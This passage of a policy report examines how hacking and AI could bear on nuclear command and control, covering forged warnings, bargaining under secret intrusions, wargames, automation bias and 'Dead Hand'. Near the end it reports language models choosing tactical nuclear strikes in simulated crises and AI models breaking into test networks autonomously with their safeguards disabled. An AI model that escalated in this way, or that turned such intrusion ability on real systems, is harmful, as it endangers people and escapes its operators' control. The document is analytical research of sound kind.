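| Availability | The system responds promptly to authorised users | Uses telephone, satellite and radio links for orders; lets one launch centre take over another's missiles |
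| Reliability | The system performs its intended function | Fires test missiles from California and simulates launches in the silos up to the point of ignition |
| Safety | The system does no harm, even when it does something unintended | Keeps missiles aimed at the ocean in peacetime |
| Integrity | Nobody changes the system or its data without authority | Requires separate codes to arm, target and launch |
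| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can see sensitive information | Keeps its weaknesses to hacking secret |
| Maintainability | Technicians can repair and update the system | Schedules work weeks or months ahead, with approval from higher command |

Some of these measures protect against accidents but not intruders. A missile aimed at the ocean would do less damage if it launched by mistake, but anyone able to order a launch might also be able to change the target. Blair said switching to a wartime target was like changing television channels.

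Secrecy can also make the equipment less reliable. Borja and Ramana explain that some engineers who build military computers may not be allowed to see the full requirements. In tests, a new guidance computer for Minuteman steered inaccurately because of rounding errors in its software. Borja and Ramana think the most likely reason for the errors was an incomplete specification.

Borja considers maintainability the hardest principle for the force to satisfy, since repairs take missiles off duty. She also argues that the Air Force handles faults poorly. It should prevent them where it can, stop one fault from disabling the whole system, and estimate how many remain. At Warren it neither prevented a known fault nor contained it. Testers found that the satellite terminal programme's forecasts of its own reliability were wrong. These cases justify her concern about future equipment, though two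 are too few to show how common such failures are. The old equipment will matter too, because delays to the Sentinel missile have led the Air Force to plan on keeping Minuteman until at least 2050, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle*.

The Air Force's practice of keeping warheads on its missiles shows most clearly how readiness conflicts with safety. In 1980, fuel leaked from an American missile and exploded, throwing the warhead out of the silo, though the warhead did not detonate. Borja and Ramana suggest storing warheads apart from missiles, which would make such accidents less dangerous. It would also prevent a hacker who had obtained every launch code from launching a nuclear weapon, because the missiles would carry no warheads.

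But technicians would have to fit the warheads before the president could launch the missiles, and an enemy might destroy the silos first. The United States could no longer launch these missiles on warning and would have to rely on its submarines to retaliate. Borja thinks it should accept less availability in return for more safety. That seems reasonable as long as the submarines can survive an attack, but anyone who expects an enemy to find them will want the silos ready.

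### Which effect is most plausible

Unal and Lewis think inadvertent launches could result from leaders unknowingly relying on false information. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider both a forged warning and a loss of communications plausible. They find a forged launch order "less credible", but add that the risk may grow.

In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, Futter (2016) is more sceptical of dramatic scenarios. He argues that hacking complicates the old difficulties of controlling nuclear weapons without fundamentally changing them. He notes that even Stuxnet took years to perfect and killed nobody, and thinks that talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" is probably exaggerated. He later told VICE News that he also feared the people operating modernised command posts would not understand their computers, and so would find it harder to recognise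 a false warning.

Herbert Lin, a computer security specialist at Stanford, is more pessimistic about the defences. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, his article, suggests that American nuclear forces may be "far more vulnerable" than policymakers realise. Lin warns that dependence on information technology could cause deterrence to fail or lead to nuclear war. He expects nuclear systems to remain vulnerable whatever engineers do, so he wants the country to change how it deploys its weapons. This is compatible with Futter's view, because a system that an intruder can easily disrupt can still be very hard for the intruder to launch from.

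Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lin and Futter both belonged to the study group that advised Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, and the same few accidents and the same claims by Blair recur in much of this literature. Nearly all the evidence is also American, so we can learn little from it about countries with weaker locks or fewer sensors.

Blocked communications are the most likely effect, since a loose card and faulty terminals have already caused them, but they mainly prevent launches. To launch a missile without authorisation or forge an order, an intruder would need secret codes, and there is no good public evidence that anyone has come close to getting them. The most plausible way for an intruder to cause a nuclear war is to forge a warning. False attacks have already appeared on commanders' screens, and an intruder who created a convincing one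 would not need the codes or keys, because the people authorised to use them would carry out the launch. This would still be very difficult, because the sensors would have to appear to agree and the president would have to act on the warning.

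## How hacking between rivals could lead to nuclear war

Breaking into a rival's nuclear systems can make nuclear war more likely by changing what leaders believe about each other's weapons, even if the intruder never forges a warning or tampers with a launch order. The intruder may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the rival may conclude that an attack is coming if it discovers the break-in.

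### An advantage nobody can reveal

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that nuclear weapons, unlike hacking, lose little of their power when an enemy learns about them, because hardly any defence could stop every missile. The Soviet Union could therefore parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. Both sides in the Cold War had a similar idea of how terrible a war would be, which made it easier to settle disputes peacefully.

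Hacking depends on flaws that the target doesn't know about and can often repair once it does. Stuxnet took years to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that has secretly disabled an enemy's weapons therefore can't say so without losing the advantage, and the enemy keeps making threats that it believes it can carry out. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem".

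An example with invented numbers shows how hacking could lead to war. Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory worth 100 points to each of them, and that either state would lose 1,000 points if it suffered a nuclear attack. If both arsenals work, the best A can get from a war is 100 minus 1,000, or −900 points. Any share of the territory is better than that, and the same is true for B, so they agree to divide it equally.

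Now suppose A breaks into B's command system before they settle. A becomes 98 per cent sure that it could delay B's missiles long enough to destroy them. Its expected loss from retaliation falls to 2 per cent of 1,000, or 20 points, so a war is worth 100 − 20 = 80 points to A, and it will reject any share below 80. B doesn't know about the intrusion and still thinks a war would be ruinous for A, so it offers half and expects A to accept, but A expects to do better by attacking.

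Both states would prefer a different deal, in which A took 85 points' worth of the territory and B kept 15. A would get more than it expects from a war, and B would avoid a nuclear attack. But B won't give up that much without evidence that its missiles are useless. If A supplies that evidence, B will repair its system. The value of a war to A then drops back to −900, and B no longer has any reason to concede.

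A prefers war to half the territory only if the chance of retaliation is below 5 per cent, since 100 − (0.05 × 1,000) = 50. If A counts a nuclear attack on itself as a loss of 10,000 points, which is probably closer to how leaders regard one, the chance must be below 0.5 per cent. Hackers who can't rehearse could hardly be that sure of preventing retaliation. A deliberate attack for this reason therefore looks unlikely against a country with a large arsenal, though less unlikely against one with only a few missiles.

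But A can make war more likely without choosing war. Nuclear crises often involve brinkmanship, in which each side lets the danger grow and waits for the other to give in. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's comparison with two climbers roped together, one of whom moves towards the cliff edge to frighten the other.

Suppose that each day of the confrontation carries a 2 per cent chance of accidental war. B is risking 20 points a day (2 per cent of 1,000) and thinks A is risking the same. It holds on because it expects A to give in soon. But A trusts its intrusion and thinks it is risking only 0.4 points a day (2 per cent of 20). If neither gives in for ten days, the chance of war reaches about 18 per cent.

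The outcome also depends on whether B detects the intrusion and can remove it. B may also believe it has found an intrusion that never happened, because its security software raised a false alarm or A planted misleading evidence. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the following results in a crisis.

| What B finds | If A has broken in | If A has not broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War is more likely, because the two sides judge their strength differently | Ordinary deterrence holds |
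| An intrusion it cannot remove | B makes concessions, or fires before it loses its weapons | B gives in to a bluff, or fires for the same reason |
| An intrusion it believes it has removed | B's weapons work, but mistrust grows | Mistrust grows over nothing |

Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous than one the hacked state discovers. Many writers worry most about discovery, because the hacked state might launch its weapons while it still can. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this is plausible, but point out that the state might instead become more cautious on learning that it is weaker than it thought. They think the worst pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can probably get in and the weak one may not notice. They describe the risk of nuclear war as tiny and the increase from hacking as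 slight.

### Canopy Wing and the North Korean tests

The main historical evidence that a government has wanted this kind of advantage is Canopy Wing, a secret US programme from late in the Cold War. East German intelligence obtained papers about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay, citing a 2014 article in an intelligence journal, list plans to short-circuit Soviet communications with microscopic carbon fibres and to block them electronically just before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not strike back. Another plan was to give Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices.

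Gartzke and Lindsay think these measures would have made sense only together with a strike on the Soviet missiles. Once its communications came back, the Soviet Union would have expected an attack and repaired the weakness, so the United States could have used the plan only once. They find it reasonable to assume that American planners have since added hacking to such methods.

That assumption is plausible, but the evidence is second-hand and does not show that any of the methods worked. The leak also complicates the argument about secrecy because, if the papers were genuine, the other side learned of the programme and neither side started a war over it.

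The press reports of American sabotage of North Korean missile tests are harder to judge because new missiles often fail without sabotage. Outsiders cannot easily tell sabotage from bad engineering, and North Korea's leaders may have the same difficulty. Spoiling a test is also much easier than disabling a whole arsenal during a crisis.

Even so, the reports concern the pair of countries that worries Gartzke and Lindsay most. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is approaching. Schneider (2026) suggests in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that it might take little to make a new nuclear state like North Korea strike first if it doubted its control over its weapons.

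### Systems that serve nuclear and conventional forces

A state could also threaten its rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. American warning satellites, for example, also help defend against shorter-range missiles.

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the danger in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. In a European war, Russia might attack those satellites so that its non-nuclear missiles could get past the defences. "But from our perspective," he says, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war." A country planning a nuclear strike would also have good reason to attack the satellites first. When Acton was writing in 2020, US policy explicitly kept open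 the option of answering a non-nuclear attack on such systems with nuclear weapons.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a country's actions lead to nuclear use that it did not intend. Bombs and anti-satellite weapons could cause this, and Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that hacking adds new ways for it to happen. A country might mistake spying for sabotage. Malware meant for a conventional system might spread to a nuclear one, because attackers seldom know every connection between the networks. Or a third country might break in, and the victim might blame the enemy it was already fighting.

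Confusion between spying and sabotage is particularly hard to avoid because nuclear rivals have strong reasons to watch each other's forces, especially in a crisis. Finding out what malware does may take longer than the crisis allows. Even if engineers quickly found that it could only copy files, the intruder could use the same opening to install destructive malware. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines this problem between the United States and China and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed". The similarity between spying and sabotage is enough to support this modest claim.

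A suspected intrusion can also be harder to disprove than a false report of missiles. If no missiles land, everyone soon knows the report was wrong. But a skilled intruder may leave no trace, so finding nothing would do little to reassure a nervous government. The government might also blame hackers when an old component breaks. Acton notes that operators would be especially tempted to do so if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible for the failure.

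Acton doubts that any state could build a "kill switch" to shut down another's command system permanently. He thinks an attack could at most act as a "pause button" that delayed a launch, and real attacks would probably achieve less. But a government may act on its fears even if they are exaggerated. Acton reports that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that their command system might be vulnerable to hacking. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three of them, including a former general in the missile forces, thought that isolation probably protected Russia's system, while another called hacking probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

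States with such fears might weaken their own safeguards in peacetime. They could remove the electronic locks on their weapons, in case hackers used the locks to block a proper order. They could also let lower-ranking officers launch if contact with the leadership failed. Either change would strengthen positive control, but an officer might then mistake a broken communication link for an attack.

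The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* replies that countries have attacked weapons able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing nuclear war, and that leaders may avoid attacking them because it seems too risky. This is a fair answer for aircraft and missiles, which states usually have a number of, but it is less convincing for warning satellites, because losing a few could leave a country unable to detect an attack.

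Separating nuclear systems from conventional ones would reduce the danger Acton describes, but Schneider argues that an attacker can be more certain what an attack will do if the network serves only nuclear forces. If that network also depends on a few central hubs, the attacker may be more tempted to disable it and strike first. She prefers a separate network spread across many small hubs, though she admits this design is the most expensive and least efficient.

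### A wargame with 580 players

Researchers have no public cases of a nuclear crisis in which one side had hacked the other's command system, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in 115 teams play through imaginary ones. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

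Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country with nuclear weapons. In the opening scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took it over. In the later scenario, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an "exploit", a way to break into the neighbour's nuclear command and control. Others had a "vulnerability", which let the neighbour break into theirs. The rest had both or neither. According to the instructions, the exploit had "a high probability of success" and would stop nuclear launches for an unknown length of time. The instructions described the vulnerability in almost the same words.

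| Condition | Used the exploit, border crisis | Used the exploit, invasion | Put nuclear forces on alert, border crisis | Used nuclear weapons, invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | About half as often | 92% | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | None provided | None provided | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | None provided | None provided | 28% | 0% |

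No team used nuclear weapons in the border crisis, and 9 per cent did so after the invasion. If the conditions had equal numbers of teams, the 21 per cent represents about six teams and the 11 per cent about three. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. All nine teams had an exploit, and the odds of that would be less than 1 in 500 if having one made no difference.

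Schneider and colleagues found little sign that fear of being hacked made teams strike first. Many players who had a vulnerability but no exploit became more cautious, and one had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Teams with an exploit were bolder. After the invasion, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included hacking its command system. Nineteen combined the hacking with other military attacks.

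Vulnerability also led some teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by automating retaliation or delegating it to junior commanders, much as Acton feared. One team told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only hacked the command system.

A wargame like this can show how people reason about an unfamiliar choice and whether changing one fact changes what they do, but not how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons, because the players faced none of the consequences. The teams also had no live opponent, so the game did not test Gartzke and Lindsay's claim that a secret intrusion would lead both sides to stand firm. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than they thought likely in practice.

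They attribute the boldness partly to overconfidence. Overconfidence is hard to judge in the teams with an exploit, since they had been told the exploit would probably work. The other teams provide better evidence. After the invasion, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans, although nothing in their instructions suggested that they had one. In the bargaining example, unjustified confidence of this kind makes war look worthwhile to A.

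### The record of restraint

Sceptics point out that states routinely hack each other and have not gone to war over it. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and finds that hacking is not associated with more violent crises and sometimes seems to calm them. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* likewise concludes from decades of research that digital conflict does not typically escalate.

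Researchers have several explanations for why cyber operations have not led to escalation so far. The damage is usually temporary, hacking provokes less anger than bombing, and a government can use it to respond to a rival without killing anyone. Effective intrusions are also difficult to prepare and maintain, which makes them poorly suited to threatening a rival. Researchers at the Cato Institute also concluded that cyber operations have not been escalatory so far, but they attributed this partly to spies having mostly run them. They warned that the first Trump administration's more aggressive policies could change that.

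This record is good evidence about ordinary hacking, but it contains almost nothing like an intrusion into nuclear command and control during a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions policymakers against assuming that hacking can calm a crisis when they have no direct experience of it. States may also behave differently once they expect a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that leaders might then be tempted to use hacking tools early, because the tools seem to work best in a surprise attack. The wargame fits this pattern, since far more teams used the exploit after the invasion than before.

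Schneider takes a position between the two camps. She doubts hacking will have the "Armageddon effects" that many fear, partly because modern warning networks have many sensors and an intruder would struggle to disable enough of them. She worries more about the centres that combine the sensors' data. If an intruder altered a little of that data, officers might stop trusting any of it, and forces already on high alert might make a fatal mistake.

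### Proposals for a ban

In *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (2017), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues for a general treaty on cyberwar. She notes that many governments object that nobody could verify compliance and that the technology changes too quickly. A ban covering only nuclear command and control might attract more support, because every nuclear state would benefit if others did not hack its systems, but it would be even harder to verify.

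Inspectors can't count hidden malware the way they count missile silos in satellite images. To check for intrusions, they would have to search a country's nuclear networks, and no government would let a rival's experts do that. The alternative would be to search the agencies that do the hacking, but they guard their methods just as closely. A state that found malware in its own system could accuse someone, but to prove the case it might have to reveal how it found the malware.

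A ban would also be difficult to write. If it allowed spying but prohibited sabotage, it would leave the confusion that worries Acton. If it prohibited both, states would have to give up intelligence that might reassure them in a crisis. States would have to say which of their shared satellites and communication links were off limits, which could show an enemy what to attack.

Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that the United States would keep to such a ban, since it would still want a way to limit the damage if deterrence failed. After watching how readily players used the exploit, Schneider and colleagues also expect a norm of restraint to be hard to reach. They add that a state would have no real way to check whether its rivals were following it.

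Acton thinks two less formal measures could work in the short term: states could limit their own riskiest operations, or agree on norms of behaviour. Neither would stop a state determined to cheat, but a government that limits its own operations avoids some of the accidents and misunderstandings its hackers might cause, whatever its rivals do. Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that, at a minimum, the president and the defence secretary should understand and approve any intrusion into another country's nuclear command system. This would stop an intelligence agency from taking that risk without their knowledge.

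States can also make intrusions less tempting by giving their command systems several separate communication links and different kinds of equipment, so that no single flaw disables everything. This requires no agreement or inspectors, and it can work without making a break-in impossible. In the bargaining example, B is safe from a deliberate attack as long as A thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that B could still retaliate. But B has to let A know that it has these backups, because they can't deter A if A doesn't know about them.

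## Present-day AI as a part of nuclear systems and as a hacking tool

Armed forces could build AI into nuclear command and control, and intruders could use AI to break in. AI here means programs that learn from examples, such as image classifiers and language models. Neither use requires superintelligence. An AI component would add a new kind of fault to the warning system. AI hacking tools make intrusions easier and let more people attempt them.

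### Where AI is in use

No government has said publicly that it lets AI decide on a nuclear launch. The confirmed American work is on detecting missiles and analysing intelligence. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that the US warning system already tracks missiles semi-automatically but leaves people to interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to help the US Space Force filter out false missile tracks, using each object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither kind of software has been publicly confirmed to help produce the warnings a president would receive.

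AI could also support decisions by weighing evidence and suggesting conclusions. The Soviet Union tried this with a much simpler program, VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that its operators mostly entered data that supported their existing belief in American aggression, which biased its estimates. The bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

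### Training a classifier without real attacks

To build a classifier, engineers give a program thousands of labelled examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It then sorts new inputs by their resemblance to those examples. This works well when the resemblance is close. When it isn't, an ordinary classifier still assigns the input to one of its categories, and it may give that category a high score because the score only compares the categories with each other.

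The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is the kind of input that could cause such a mistake. It flew as high as a missile, so a classifier trained on small research rockets and submarine missiles would probably have classified it as a missile, as the Russian radar operators did.

Engineers have plenty of data on single launches from missile tests and recent wars. But nobody has carried out a massive nuclear attack, so there are no recordings of hundreds of warheads and decoys arriving while explosions blind the radars. Engineers would have to train the classifier on simulations, which contain their own guesses about the enemy. Parnas made the same objection to the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative. An enemy could also change its tactics to fool the classifier.

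Some invented numbers show how much depends on the error rate. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A classifier detects 999 attacks out of 1,000 and gives a false warning on one quiet day in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a warning is real is

(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.00001) ≈ 9 per cent.

About ten in eleven warnings would be false, even from this very good classifier. If a crisis raised the chance of attack that day to one in 1,000, the same warning would be 99 per cent likely to be real, provided that false warnings stayed as rare as before. They might not, because sensors pick up a lot of unusual activity during a crisis. If false warnings became 100 times as common, a warning would be only 50 per cent likely to be real.

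Nobody could confirm such figures in advance. By the 3/t rule, engineers would need about 300,000 days (some 820 years) without a false warning to show that the false-warning rate was as low as one day in 100,000. They could test the detection rate only against simulated attacks.

### Automation bias

A person usually checks a classifier's results to catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, weakens that check. Petrov rejected his computer's warning in 1983, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the worry that an officer in the same position might trust the machine. A program's good record makes this more likely, because an officer who has seen it give thousands of correct answers has had little practice in doubting it.

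For example, in March 2003 the American crew of a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. British investigators found that the classification rules were too broad, that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to trust the system. The computer followed written rules rather than learning from examples, so the case is evidence about how people behave, not about modern AI.

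People also differ in how much they trust machines. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, but a short course could lead people to rely on AI too much.

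Agahi cites a more recent case from the war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The warning is sensible, but the military's use of AI in the campaign does not by itself prove that AI caused this mistake.

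### How AI could reduce false warnings

Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to think. Schwartz and Horowitz add that more accurate warning would mean fewer missed attacks, which might discourage an enemy from a surprise strike.

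This argument is strongest for common causes of confusion, such as falling rocket bodies, reflected sunlight and test launches. The satellites record thousands of these events, so engineers can train a classifier on real examples and measure its mistakes. AI would have helped less in June 1980. A program trained on NORAD's normal messages would probably have flagged the random 2s, but so would the ordinary software NORAD added afterwards, which compared outgoing messages with the input data. Such software is also much easier to test.

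Engineers could limit the harm by letting the AI flag a warning as possibly false but never issue one. Its worst mistake would then be to make leaders dismiss a real attack. A country with submarines at sea could still retaliate, though it might lose the missiles in its silos. That risk would be worth taking for the United States, but a country with a few vulnerable missiles might not accept it.

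The design also has to preserve the two-sensor rule. If one learned program interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a fault in that program could make both sources falsely indicate the same attack.

### The Soviet "Dead Hand" and automated threats

Automated retaliation is the most extreme use of machines in nuclear command. The usual example is Perimeter, the Soviet reserve launch system, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once the system was switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

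Dead Hand is sometimes called an automated launch system, but the people who call it that also report that an officer still had to decide whether to launch. The system also waited for a nuclear explosion, so a false report of missiles would not have been enough to activate it. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, arguing that new weapons leave leaders too little time to decide. Very few specialists support removing people from the decision. Submarines that can retaliate hours or days later solve the same problem without letting a computer decide to launch.

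Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that leaders might also automate a launch to make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver could win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Giving a computer control of the launch might have a similar effect.

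They tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. At first he did not mention nuclear weapons. In two later versions he threatened to use at least one if NATO ignored the warning. In one he kept the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants in the first two experiments read one of these two versions, and the members of parliament in the third read both. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

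| Participants | Would Russia use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line? | Should NATO cross the line? | Might Russia use one by mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points more likely with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 11% without | 13 points more likely with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | More likely with automation | No significant difference | More likely with automation |
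| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (39% and 39%) | Support about 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference (28% and 26%) |

Any explicit nuclear threat had a clearer effect than automation. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon was 35 per cent after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit threat. The wording also mattered. In the first experiment, participants were told outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments left this out because a real system might have an override.

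Automation made the politicians less willing to defy Russia, yet it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought an automated system would give them a better excuse for backing down. The average change was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, so the evidence that automation works as a threat is weak.

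In reality, a leader would also have to convince the enemy that the machine was switched on, whereas in the experiments intelligence agencies confirmed this. An enemy might suspect a hidden override, and proving there was none could mean revealing software that would be useful to hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. They also warn of errors that spread faster than people can react, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but no one could expect a similar recovery after an automated nuclear launch.

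### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

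On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted each other's moves, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

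In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the less powerful kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The table shows the share of each model's games in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
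| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages come from only three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it in one case. In the other two, the accident rule turned a "final nuclear warning" and a campaign of limited strikes by GPT-5.2 into full-scale attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and the other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

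GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games against other models, it lost every time and usually stayed below the nuclear threshold. When the scenario set a time limit, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Still, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model, and engineers face the same problem with any warning software they can test only in peacetime.

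The games are weak evidence about what governments would do. No government has given a language model authority over nuclear weapons, and the models' choices in the games had no real consequences. Their instructions assigned them personalities, including one risk-taking leader, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Their training text included Cold War strategists' arguments for limited nuclear strikes. A real leader would have advisers and allies, and could take time to negotiate outside a fixed list of options. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

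They are better evidence about the advice a model might give. Payne cites an earlier study that put language models and national security experts through the same simulated US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their answers depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. An officer who asked a model for options in a crisis could therefore get more dangerous advice by mentioning a deadline. Governments can test for this before using a model, and researchers have begun to build standard tests, such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

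### What AI hackers can do

AI has improved very quickly as a hacking tool. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

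On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest of these, without human help in every run they completed. It imitates a company network with stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

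The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. But it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

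The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested the model on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

None of these results shows that AI could break into a nuclear launch system. The simulated attacks began with access to the network, whereas an intruder facing an air gap would first have to get malicious code across it. Company networks also run commercial software that the models have learned a great deal about, while a missile's electronics do not. A failed attempt in a test has no consequences, but in a real launch system it might alert the operators. Finding a software flaw also would not reveal the launch codes.

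The nuclear force's suppliers, contractors and office networks resemble the test networks much more closely. Intruders had entered some of them before these models existed. An attacker could use stolen designs to tamper with a part or to build a copy of a military system to practice on, which would remove one of the obstacles that made Stuxnet so hard to repeat. AI probably reduces the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of recruiting an insider or planting a component.

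Safeguards on public models will keep many people from using them for hacking, but they don't constrain the developer's own staff or anyone who steals the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download one and try to remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in early 2026. It cautioned that they might take longer to match the larger advances made since then.

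### Faster repairs, and the outages of November 2026

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before intruders do. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes such flaws in software embedded in connected devices, including equipment for critical infrastructure. The British government is testing advanced models for its cyber defence. Defenders of nuclear systems have an advantage because they can give an AI the secret designs that an intruder would first have to steal.

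People still have to repair the flaws that AI finds, and hurried repairs cause failures of their own. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA and several banks blamed their outages on hasty repairs of flaws that AI had found.

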